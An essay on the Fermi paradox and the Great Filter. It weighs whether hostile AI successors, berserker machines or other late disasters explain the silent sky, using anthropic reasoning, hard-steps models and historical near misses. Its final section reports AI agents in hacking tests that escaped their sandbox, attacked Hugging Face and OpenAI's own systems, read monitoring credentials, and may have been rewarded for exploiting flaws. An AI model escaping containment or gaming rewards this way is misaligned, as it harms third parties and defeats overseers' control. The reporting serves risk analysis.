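Perhaps successors could spread but would not want to. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will hand over more decisions to AI as their affairs become too complex for their members to manage. According to Universe Today, he thinks a truly rational AI would reject human motives for space travel, such as romance. *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* (2023) reports a similar proposal by the mathematician Daniel Vallstrom.

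Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that natural selection will not shape whatever comes after humans, so it need not be aggressive or expansionist. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably have some interest in expansion. If it killed them for resources or security, it would have the same reasons to look beyond its own planet.

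Ivliev agrees with Popov that an AI might see no point in prestige projects, but rationality does not determine what an AI wants. He says a civilisation should send out backups of itself if

*pV* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation living in one place, *V* is the value it puts on its own survival, and *c* is the cost of the backups. The formula is rough, since it assumes backups would work and the civilisation cares about the very distant future. But *c* is tiny. One 10-kilogram probe a year, travelling at one per cent of light speed, would have less kinetic energy than a ten-millionth of the energy humanity uses in that year.

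Other writers expect advanced minds to turn inwards and pack ever more computation into a small space, or to sleep until the universe is colder and each joule buys more computation. Ivliev replies that either kind could still send a few probes elsewhere. A sleeping civilisation would also want to stop others from using up its stars before it woke.

A comment on Lewis's essay imagines an AI that only stimulates its own reward signal and so needs few resources. Even that AI would have reason to protect itself from asteroids, its ageing star and younger civilisations.

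Many AIs, perhaps most, might still stay at home. But Popov's explanation works only if reasoning alone leads nearly every AI to the same goals, and nobody has shown that it would. Natural selection would also begin once machines copied themselves, because those that spread would soon outnumber those that didn't, whatever the first machine's goals were.

### Quiet expansion

Ivliev accepts that a civilisation with self-sufficient machines would spread, but doubts that we would notice. He expects small probes that use little power, hibernate for long periods and leave planets with life alone. In his example, a civilisation launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach every star system within 100 light years. If each successful probe builds two or three more, there will be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years, and present searches for waste heat would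 detect none of them.

This reply to Lewis is the hardest to test. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) notes that much of the Solar System remains unsearched, and raises the question of what AI models might find in existing pictures of the Moon.

But Ivliev does not think that quiet expansion fully explains the silence. He would expect an old civilisation of this kind within reach to have left some trace nearby, and he takes the lack of any trace as evidence that no such civilisation existed. In his account, the hard step comes before a civilisation's machines can sustain themselves in space. A hostile AI that outlived its makers and ran their industry would be well placed to pass that step.

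A hostile successor would also have less reason to stay quiet than Ivliev's civilisations, which do so because they are cautious, respect living worlds and fear machines that copy themselves without limit. An AI that had killed its makers for their land and energy would need some other reason to leave nearly all the starlight unused. It would also have to restrain every copy of itself. If each of a million probes had a one in a million chance of starting a conspicuous branch, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none did. With a billion probes, the chance would be effectively zero.

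*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that AI may be present almost everywhere and ignore biological species, which it would see as neither a threat nor a resource. This could explain why nobody has spoken to or attacked us, but not why we can't see the machines, since an AI that ignored us would have no reason to hide.

### Expansion close to the speed of light

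If successors spread fast enough, few civilisations would see them coming. If they start at distance *D* and their front moves at speed *v*, their first light reaches us after *D*/*c* and the front arrives after *D*/*v*, so we have a warning time of *D*/*v* − *D*/*c*. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the front has not yet reached a fraction 1 − (*v*/*c*)<sup>3</sup> of the volume from which the successors' spread is visible.

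| Speed of the front (share of light speed) | Warning from 100,000 light years away | Warning from 100 million light years away | Share of the space that can still see it coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900,000 years | 900 million years | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 100 million years | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 11 million years | 27% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 3% |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 100,000 years | 0.3% |

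*Once we can see them, it's too late*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a version of this idea that Hanson himself has put forward and that Daniel Varga suggested earlier, in 2008. A civilisation that can still look at the sky must be somewhere no front has reached. If the fronts move at nearly the speed of light, it will probably see nothing.

The necessary speeds are extreme. If probes travelled at half the speed of light, most of the places the light has reached would still have a long warning. At 0.999 of light speed, a probe weighing one gram has as much kinetic energy as 460,000 tonnes of TNT. It would have to survive collisions with dust on the way and then shed all that energy to stop. Particle accelerators push protons even closer to the speed of light, but nobody knows how to stop a probe at its destination.

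Speed also cannot explain why we see no successors that arose long ago in our own Galaxy. An expansion at nearly the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in about 100,000 years, so any that began earlier would have reached us by now. Every fast successor here would therefore have had to start within the last hundred-thousandth of the Galaxy's history. The explanation works better for distant galaxies, but AI would not be a filter there either, because machines would be filling the universe out of our sight. If that were common, it would also be surprising that a young species like ours still arose so late.

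### One civilisation's machines destroy the rest

The other replies work only if nearly all successors behave alike, but the berserker hypothesis requires only one exception. The hypothesis, named after a series of novels by Fred Saberhagen, is that some civilisation released self-copying machines that destroy every other civilisation they find. The astronomer David Brin observed in 1983 that this need happen only once to determine the state of the whole Galaxy.

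Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, proposes a related solution in which the first civilisation to spread eliminates the rest. He warns that it predicts a future for our civilisation "even worse than extinction". Nobody has eliminated us, so we may be the first, in which case we would destroy the others.

Humanity's survival is a problem for the berserker hypothesis. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong concluded in 2013 that even slowly multiplying berserkers would very probably have found us by now. Machines built to prevent rivals could also have sterilised the Earth long before humans evolved, since oxygen has marked it as a promising place for life for more than two billion years.

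Berserkers that wait for radio signals fit the facts better. Humans have been broadcasting for only about a century. If a machine near the closest star, 4.2 light years away, detected the first broadcasts and set out at one per cent of light speed, it would arrive more than 400 years after the broadcasts began. But a machine that slow might arrive too late to stop a young civilisation from launching its own ships. Machines already waiting in the Solar System could act in time, but evidently none has attacked us yet.

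One comment on Lewis's essay, under the name "The Berzerker's Garden", imagines outposts deep in the crust of every planet that strike only when a civilisation becomes both able and inclined to take over the Galaxy. This would explain our survival and the silence, but almost no observation could count against it. The outposts would also have to operate this way for billions of years without any branch of them starting a conspicuous expansion.

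Even if berserkers exist, AI would not be a technological filter in the usual sense, because most of the victims would have been killed by another civilisation's machines rather than their own inventions, whether or not they had built any AI.

### What the silence leaves open about AI

In 2014 Armstrong argued that either the Great Filter is early or AI is hard. If an AI could easily colonise the universe, whatever stops most species must do so before they build one. That obstacle must lie behind us if AI is easy for a species at our stage, but it could still lie between our stage and AI if AI is hard. Progress since 2014 has made it less plausible that AI is very hard, although no present system could run an industry without people.

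Even if AI is easy to build, another danger might end nearly all species just before they build it. That would be an odd coincidence, because different species would presumably make their inventions in different orders. One species might engineer a pathogen shortly before it builds AI, and another long after.

None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis imagines a universe in which a planet has a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of producing intelligent life, and that life then has a one in ten chance of surviving an intelligence explosion. Even if all 10<sup>22</sup> stars in the observable universe had such a planet, the expected number of other civilisations would be 10<sup>−78</sup>. The sky would be just as silent if the chance of surviving were nine in ten, so we cannot infer that chance from the silence.

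A friendly AI would be about as visible as a hostile one if both spread. Seeing neither suggests that few civilisations within range have built any lasting AI, but it doesn't show what share of those AIs turned on their makers.

Lewis also concludes that the more confident people are that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect hostile AI to be the main danger, and that greater fear of AI should make them more inclined to think the filter lies behind us. This is sound if successors would usually be visible. But someone who fears AI can accept the argument and conclude that civilisations are rare. Someone who insists on a late filter must expect a different danger that stops nearly every species before it can leave a lasting successor, and humanity's prospects would be no better.

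## What our own place and date in the universe imply

Some philosophers treat our existence as evidence about where the filter lies. A late filter may let many more species reach our stage than an early one would, even if they go no further. If people are more likely to find themselves in a universe with many observers like them, a late filter becomes more probable, and so does an invention that could cause it. Philosophers disagree about whether people should reason from their own existence in this way.

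### Two rules

The self-indication assumption is that people should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers in their situation that each hypothesis implies. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called the reference class.

Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, illustrates self-indication with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin falls heads and a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. Before anyone looks at a room number, self-indication makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails produces 100 times as many people, while self-sampling leaves the odds even. If someone then finds they are in room seven, the odds change, because a random person is 100 times as likely to be in that room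 if the coin fell heads. Self-indication now gives even odds, and self-sampling makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

The doomsday argument applies self-sampling to the human species. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If trillions more follow, we are unusually early, so the argument concludes that a short future is more likely. Self-indication blocks this conclusion because the extra weight it gives to a large population exactly cancels the low probability of being this early.

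### Grace's argument in numbers

Grace (2010) showed in *SIA doomsday* that self-indication again favours doom if there is a Great Filter. In a region with a million suitable planets and a silent sky, an early filter might let only one planet, ours, reach our stage, or all million might reach it before a late filter stops them. Self-indication multiplies the odds of the late filter by a million, because it puts a million times as many civilisations in our position. Someone who at first thought the early filter 1,000 times as likely as the late one should then think the late filter 1,000 times as likely as the early one.

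A late filter can become likely even if it starts with a tiny probability. In an example of Grace's that Xu quotes, someone gives a one in a billion chance that half the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects at most one order of magnitude of it to lie ahead. If the whole filter is 22 orders of magnitude, there are at least ten billion times as many civilisations at our stage if half of it lies ahead. Weighting the two cases by those numbers turns odds of a billion to one against into at least ten to one in favour.

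Self-sampling doesn't change the odds if the reference class contains only people at our stage, because everyone in it is at our stage whichever filter is real. If the class also includes people at later stages, the doomsday argument returns. Suppose a civilisation that gets past our stage goes on to produce 10<sup>20</sup> people. A random member of its whole history would have about a one in a billion chance of being among the first 100 billion. If a late filter ends every civilisation at our stage, that chance is one, so self-sampling favours the late filter by a factor of a billion.

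Grace's summary of her thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, concludes that the main rules generally imply that more of the filter lies ahead than people would otherwise think. The abstract of the thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010), qualifies this for self-sampling, which gives different results with some parameters. The choice of reference class matters a great deal, and there is no agreed way to make it.

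Hanson accepted the argument and wrote in *Very Bad News*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had drastically raised his estimate of the danger to humanity and was far more eager to improve refuges. But if the filter lies ahead, refuges offer limited comfort, because other civilisations could have reasoned the same way and built them too, and nearly all would still have failed.

### Why the argument points away from AI

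Self-indication favours a late filter, which must leave the sky silent. A hostile AI that spread through space would not do so, as Grace pointed out in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010), so the two arguments together favour a destroyer over an expanding AI. Suppose someone starts out 1,000 to one in favour of an early filter, and thinks that if the filter is early, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of falling to a hostile AI. Grace's update reverses the odds to 1,000 to one in favour of a late filter. If that filter is a destroyer that strikes before anyone builds a lasting AI, the chance that it will destroy us rises to about 99.9 per cent, while the chance that AI will displace us falls from about 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

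Grace later included the combined result in a list of possible accounts of the important things happening in the world, several of which conflict with one another. If people take this kind of reasoning and the empty sky seriously, she wrote, humanity is very likely in a Great Filter that will probably kill it and is unlikely to be AI. Miller draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same tension. He argues that convincing evidence for both the Great Filter and unfriendly AI should possibly make humanity more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one.

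Inferring from a late filter that something destroys civilisations is weaker than it looks, because self-indication favours any hypothesis that allows many civilisations at our stage. Xu quotes an example by Jay Olson and Toby Ord in which someone thinks it equally likely that civilisations can expand at 10 or 90 per cent of light speed. Self-indication makes that person 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed, since slow expansion leaves room for about 1,000 times as many civilisations like ours, without any of them having to be destroyed.

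Self-indication gives even more weight to an absolute barrier to interstellar travel than to a destroyer, because the barrier is consistent with more civilisations at our stage. If a destroyer spares one civilisation in a million, the silence is consistent with only about a million civilisations at our stage, whereas it is consistent with any number of them if interstellar travel is impossible. A species confined to its own planetary system could still live there for a very long time.

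### Doubts about self-indication

The best-known objection is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They plan a simple experiment to decide between the theories, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Most people find his reasoning absurd, but it follows from self-indication, and Grace's argument has the same form.

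The rule leads to other strong claims about astronomy. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* uses it to argue that life spreads naturally between planetary systems, because a universe where this happens contains more observers. The Galaxy should then have many planets with life even if life hardly ever starts from scratch.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects self-indication must accept the original doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. Accepting self-indication and rejecting it therefore both have consequences that most people would rather avoid, which is a good reason not to let either choice override ordinary evidence by a factor of a million.

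#### Tomasik's ranking

Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, rates many explanations of the silence by how plausible they are on ordinary evidence, how well they fit each rule, and how much people could do to reduce suffering if they were true. For self-sampling, his reference class includes evolved creatures and the artificial minds that might follow them.

| Explanation | Ordinary evidence | With self-indication | With self-sampling alone |
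|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | High | Low | High |
| Late filter | Low to medium | High | High |
| Spacefaring civilisations soon die | Low | High | High |
| Advanced minds turn inwards | Low | High | Low |
| Aliens hide and watch us | Low | High | Low |
| Berserkers kill young civilisations | Low | Low | Low |

Tomasik thinks that, on ordinary evidence, early filters are probably orders of magnitude stronger than late ones. The path to our stage has many more steps than the path from here to the stars, and the origin of life seems much harder than building AI and self-replicating spacecraft. He too excludes rogue AI, and thinks a late filter would have to be some other disaster that civilisations cause, perhaps through a very destructive technology that always comes before AI.

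His own calculation still favours a late filter. He assumes about 11 trillion potentially habitable planets near enough for their inhabitants to have reached us. In the early-filter case, one planet in 10<sup>12</sup> produces a civilisation at our stage, which then has a 10 per cent chance of expanding. In the late-filter case, one in 10,000 does, but colonisation is impossible for some unknown reason. He starts with odds of 1,000 to one against the late filter. Self-indication multiplies the late filter's odds by 10<sup>8</sup>, making it 100,000 times as likely as the early filter.

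Tomasik advised people to believe that the world will end but act as if the filter were early, because their choices would affect vastly more beings if humanity could spread.

#### Armstrong's decision-based approach

In February 2015, Tomasik revised his answer using Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. Under this theory, people use ordinary probabilities and choose as if they controlled the decisions of everyone who reasons the same way. They do not ask which of many similar observers they are, or give extra probability to hypotheses with more observers.

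Imagine a universe with 10<sup>12</sup> suitable planets. With an early filter, a million civilisations reach our stage and one in ten of those expands through space. With a late filter, all 10<sup>12</sup> reach our stage and one in ten million expands. Either way, 100,000 civilisations expand. If every civilisation that reaches our stage contains someone facing the same choice, those people have the same total influence on the distant future in both cases. There are a million times as many of them with a late filter, but each has one-millionth the chance of affecting what happens after expansion, so Grace's factor disappears.

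Only the ordinary evidence remains, and Tomasik thinks it supports an early filter. He concludes that people should act roughly as if Earth is "pretty rare but not extremely rare". If civilisations were so rare that most of the universe stayed empty for ever, all decision-makers together would have little effect, so he gives that possibility less weight. The answer also depends on what people care about. Someone who mainly wants to help people alive now would have a million times as many people to help under the late filter. Armstrong's approach is therefore a guide to how to act and does not establish which filter is real.

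#### Counting simulated observers

Drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, Xu accepts self-indication for the sake of argument but reaches a different conclusion. A civilisation that spread between galaxies could run computer simulations of people in our apparent situation who could not tell that they were simulated. If such people exist, anyone who accepts self-indication has to count them too.

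Suppose such a civilisation would create, per galaxy, a trillion simulated observers like us for every real one that would exist if a late filter stopped everybody. Self-indication then favours expansion with simulations by a trillion to one. Even someone who started out giving only a one in a million chance that such simulations were possible and conscious would end up favouring them by about a million to one.

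On this view, self-indication supports the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, and has no strong implications for late filters in the world outside it. People who accept Grace's update because of a million extra civilisations have no obvious reason to reject the much larger update for simulated ones. If they find the simulation conclusion incredible, they should also trust Grace's conclusion less. Xu and Shulman do not endorse self-indication, and prefer something closer to Armstrong's approach. A late filter remains possible, but this argument greatly weakens the claim that our existence makes a destroyer nearly certain.

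### Carter's hard steps

Our date in the history of the Earth gives a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life required several hard steps, each of which would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Cancer researchers had used the same mathematics since 1953, because a cell becomes cancerous only after several rare mutations. Each cell is very unlikely to acquire them all, but a body has so many cells that one often does.

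If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps spread out fairly evenly, as they did in Hanson's puzzle about locks. The average time left at the end is *T*/(*n* + 1), where *T* is the whole habitable period.

Moore (2022), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, puts *T*, the length of time the Earth is habitable, at about 5.5 billion years, of which about a billion remain. One hard step would leave 2.75 billion years on average, four would leave 1.1 billion, and six about 800 million. In 2008 Carter suggested six steps: the origin of life, bacteria, complex cells, sex, animals with many cells, and intelligence.

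This is weak evidence for any particular number of hard steps. With only one, a species would still have an 18 per cent chance of arriving in the last billion years. As with the locks, we also cannot tell from the dates how hard each step was.

### Expanding civilisations and our early arrival

The formula makes our date in the history of the universe look oddly early. Small stars can shine for trillions of years. With six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for 55 billion years would be a million times as likely to produce a civilisation as one with the Earth's 5.5 billion. If such planets are common and nothing interferes, nearly all civilisations should appear in the very distant future.

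In 2021, Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson proposed an explanation, which Moore reviews. They call aliens "loud" (others often say "grabby") if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" if they don't do all three. No new civilisations can arise in space that loud ones hold, and loud ones eventually fill the universe. Civilisations like ours can therefore appear only while there is still empty space, so any that exist must be early.

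The model has three main variables: the number of hard steps, the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes loud, and the speed of expansion. In each simulation, loud civilisations appear at random and spread until they meet their neighbours. Hanson and his co-authors discard the runs in which we would already see a loud civilisation. In a typical remaining run, loud civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, but they expand so fast that their light has not reached us. Humanity's descendants would meet one in about 200 million years. By then it might control a million galaxies.

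#### How many quiet civilisations end

Let *p* be the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes loud. The lower *p* is, the more quiet civilisations there must be for each loud one. Moore reports how small *p* must be for us to expect even one other civilisation in various places, if the quiet stage lasts a million years on average. The last column converts each value into the strength of a late filter.

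| Where there would be another civilisation | Required value of *p* | Strength of the late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere along our past light cone (the places and times whose light reaches us now) | Below 1 in 1,000 | Above 3 |
| In our Galaxy at some time | Below 1 in 10,000 | Above 4 |
| In our Galaxy now | Below 1 in 10 million | Above 7 |

The model therefore links the number of dead or silent neighbours to our own prospects. If our Galaxy has ever had another civilisation, at least 9,999 in 10,000 quiet civilisations probably never expand. If humanity is typical and has a one in a hundred chance of becoming loud, our Galaxy has probably never had another civilisation, and its silence needs no technological filter. The model does not show which of these is true. Nor does it show why quiet civilisations fail to expand, because it counts a species that dies in a plague the same as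 one that prefers to stay at home. A hostile AI that replaced its makers and spread would count as loud.

The case for the model depends on our having appeared surprisingly early. That claim treats us as a typical civilisation, a form of self-sampling, and assumes that planets around small stars can support advanced life for tens of billions of years or more. If they can't, our date is much less surprising. The Earth's date of formation doesn't settle whether we are early. Tomasik cites a calculation by Peter Behroozi and Molly Peeples that the Earth formed before 92 per cent of the similar planets that will ever exist, but also a blogger's estimates that it formed later than 51 or 72 per cent of planetary systems.

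Moore considers the model a significant advance but finds some of its assumptions questionable. Hanson and his co-authors note that it also assumes that we could see the edge of an expanding civilisation. If we could not, many more arrangements would fit the evidence.

### Were the early steps really hard?

If biology accounts for more of the filter, technology has to account for less. Mills and co-authors challenged the biological part in 2025. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026), Mills and co-authors examined the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They proposed a model in which none of them has to be intrinsically improbable.

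On this account, humans appeared when they did because the environment had to change first. Large animals, for example, could hardly have evolved before the air contained enough oxygen. A step that happened only once on Earth need not have been unlikely, since the first organisms to make it could have taken over the habitat and prevented others from making it.

If Mills and co-authors are right, species like ours may be more common, and a late filter would have more of the silence to explain. But the early filter could simply move from biology to geology. A planet might need a rare history to open the same windows at the right times, and observers would find such a history behind them however rare it was. (Survival biases the record of past disasters in the same way.)

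Prokopenko and colleagues instead argue for two very hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each needs a code and an interpreter that can read it. Genes specify proteins, but a cell can read its genes only with machinery that the genes themselves specify. Neither part is much use without the other, so both have to evolve together and remain stable despite errors. In the paper's notation, a lasting system has to satisfy two equations at once: *I* = *f*(*C*), because the code *C* specifies the interpreter *I*, and *C* = *g*(*I*), because the organism that the interpreter helps to build reproduces the code.

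Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that the route to such a system may resemble a narrow path over a mountain pass, where small disturbances push a population off the path. The population can then settle into a stable way of life that never leads to the new code. They present this as a conjecture, and it gives no probability for either step. If each step had a one in 10<sup>10</sup> chance of happening, the two would account for 20 of Hanson's 22 orders of magnitude, leaving at most two for any invention.

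## Accidents, near misses and the record of survival on Earth

Arguments from our place in the universe apply equally to most late filters. People can distinguish between these dangers by asking how long humanity has lived with each one and how close each has come to causing disaster.

### Two hundred thousand years of natural dangers

Humans have never gone extinct, so we can't measure the rate of human extinction from past cases. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead asked which rates would make our survival so far implausible. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e<sup>−μ*t*</sup>. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be only about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly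 lower.

| Record of survival | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, cautious date) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (all species of *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These limits cover all natural causes together, including any that nobody has identified, and they agree with other evidence. The highest fossil estimate of the extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 per million years for each species, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance each year. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years. Our ancestors would have lived through about a dozen of these, so eruptions this large can rarely be fatal to the whole species.

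If other species are as hardy as ours, natural extinction is a very weak filter. Even at an annual risk of one in 14,000, the chance of extinction over a thousand years is about 7 per cent, which gives a filter strength of 0.03.

The method works only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Modern travel, for instance, could make a natural disease worse. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for the risk of extinction from natural disease to be one in 1,000 a year, modern conditions would need to have raised it by a factor of at least 14, and perhaps more than 870. Our ancestors' survival sets no limit on the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

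### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

Nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945. If the chance of one is *p* each year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>81</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/81</sup> ≈ 0.036.

The yearly chance has therefore been below about 3.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, which is a weak limit, as the table shows.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next century |
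|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The long peace is good evidence against a yearly chance of 10 per cent, but it barely helps distinguish between the last three rows. The peace would have to last about 3,000 years to bring the upper limit on the yearly chance down to one in 1,000.

The limit also applies to the average risk, and some years were much more dangerous than others. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote President Kennedy's judgement that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". The absence of war doesn't show that he was wrong, because even at odds of one in three, war would be avoided two times out of three. If we assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, which a history of peace cannot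 test, Kennedy's lower figure would make the extinction risk in 1962 more than four times the loosest limit on natural risk.

Newer technologies have almost no record. By the same formula, ten years without a disaster would limit the yearly chance of one only to 26 per cent, and a single year would limit it to 95 per cent. Those years count only if the disaster was possible at the time. There may be no one alive who could make a pathogen that ends civilisation, and no AI can yet run an industry without people. If so, there are not yet any years to count for these dangers.

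### The anthropic shadow

These calculations, like the cosmic-ray argument about colliders, face the objection that any species that looks back will find that it survived, however common disasters are. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom used the title phrase for past disasters that no survivor could discover. People could never find the crater of an asteroid 100 kilometres across that hit the Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković and colleagues argued that people who rely on the historical record therefore underestimate such risks.

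In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 worlds, 50 have no eruption and five have an eruption that people survive. Survivors therefore find an eruption in their past on five worlds out of 55, or 9 per cent, although the true chance of 50 per cent is 5.5 times as high. If the disaster always killed everyone, survivors would never find one in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history would then give no confidence in any estimate of the risk.

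Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors in a dangerous world find fewer past disasters than the real rate would suggest. But a dangerous world also rarely has survivors, so a long history of survival is itself evidence that the world is fairly safe. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, and therefore rejects the anthropic shadow argument.

Suppose people have survived eleven periods of a million years each and found signs of one eruption. The chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven. Among species that survive, this history is about four times as common if the chance is one in two. But a species is about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the chance is one in eleven (39 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent). Overall, the evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to one, the same ratio as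 if eruptions never killed anyone.

Thomas also imagines a scientist who studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She could have discovered that humans had died out, so she has nothing to correct for, and she treats their long survival as evidence of a low rate. A human who knows the same facts has no good reason to disagree with her.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had checked their own limits for this kind of bias, assuming that a species needs time to develop science before it can study its past. If that development is a matter of chance, the limit of one in 14,000 loosens by a factor of only about 1.2, however slow the development usually is. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have a short history behind them. The exception is a model in which science always takes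 close to 200,000 years. Every species able to study its past would then have survived that long, so its survival would be no evidence that the risk was low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible, partly because some Africans made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread. Thomas thinks that even this model needs no correction, because it assumes that humans lasted long enough to become scientists, which is itself part of the evidence.

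Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's date of formation to conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, that vacuum decay happens in any one region less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas's reasoning, applied to the same question, gives a stricter limit of once every 4.5 billion years, based only on the 13.7 billion years in which no such event has happened here.

Thomas grants that his argument depends on a disputed choice about how people should reason from their own existence. The case against the anthropic shadow still seems stronger, because the Martian and the human have the same relevant evidence. The dispute hardly matters for nuclear war, since a war would probably leave survivors who remembered it. If one war in a thousand caused extinction, Ćirković and colleagues' formula would raise the estimated chance of war by only about 0.1 per cent.

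### Two nuclear false alarms

Since survival tells us so little about recent inventions, people also study the occasions when something nearly went wrong.

On 9 November 1979, warning computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado displayed data from a training exercise as if it were a large Soviet missile attack. Nuclear missile crews went on higher alert and fighter planes took off. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected no missiles.

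On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles launched from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had probably set off the satellite's sensors.

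Independent sensors stopped the first alarm, while stopping the second depended much more on the judgement of one man, Petrov. But he could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leaders would still have had to believe it and order a response, and nobody knows what they would have done.

### Laboratory escapes

The H1N1 type of influenza disappeared from the human population in 1957. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-east China and soon spread to the Soviet Union and around the world. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so this strain must have spent most of the intervening years in storage.

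The most likely explanations for the outbreak are a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial that used live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes it to an accidental release during laboratory work, and notes that many samples were sensitive to temperature, as weakened vaccine strains often are. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 had already urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain.

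Nothing stopped the 1977 virus from spreading, and it circulated for months before either government reported it. People under about 20 had no immunity. Most of them had only a mild illness because the strain itself was mild, and precautions played no part.

A smallpox outbreak the following year was contained. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease in August 1978 and died. Investigators never agreed on how the virus had reached her. Her mother also caught it but recovered. Health officials isolated and vaccinated their contacts, and nobody else fell ill. Officials could find and protect the people at risk because smallpox has a distinctive rash and an effective vaccine, whereas the 1977 influenza looked like any other influenza.

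In 2005 a mistake nearly caused a repeat of the events of 1977. Laboratories in 18 countries received kits for testing their skills that contained samples of H2N2, a type of influenza to which nobody born after 1968 had immunity. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

### AI agents outside their tests

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had ordered it. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that they were trying to succeed at their assigned tasks.

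Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's own technical report. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty let the test continue. The agents later broke into some of OpenAI's own systems too, and could read the monitoring tool's credentials. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

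Other companies then disclosed breaches by their own models. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, Google's Gemini into three companies, and a Meta model into one. All three developers blamed test environments that had been connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got around existing barriers, so their case is stronger evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their systems.

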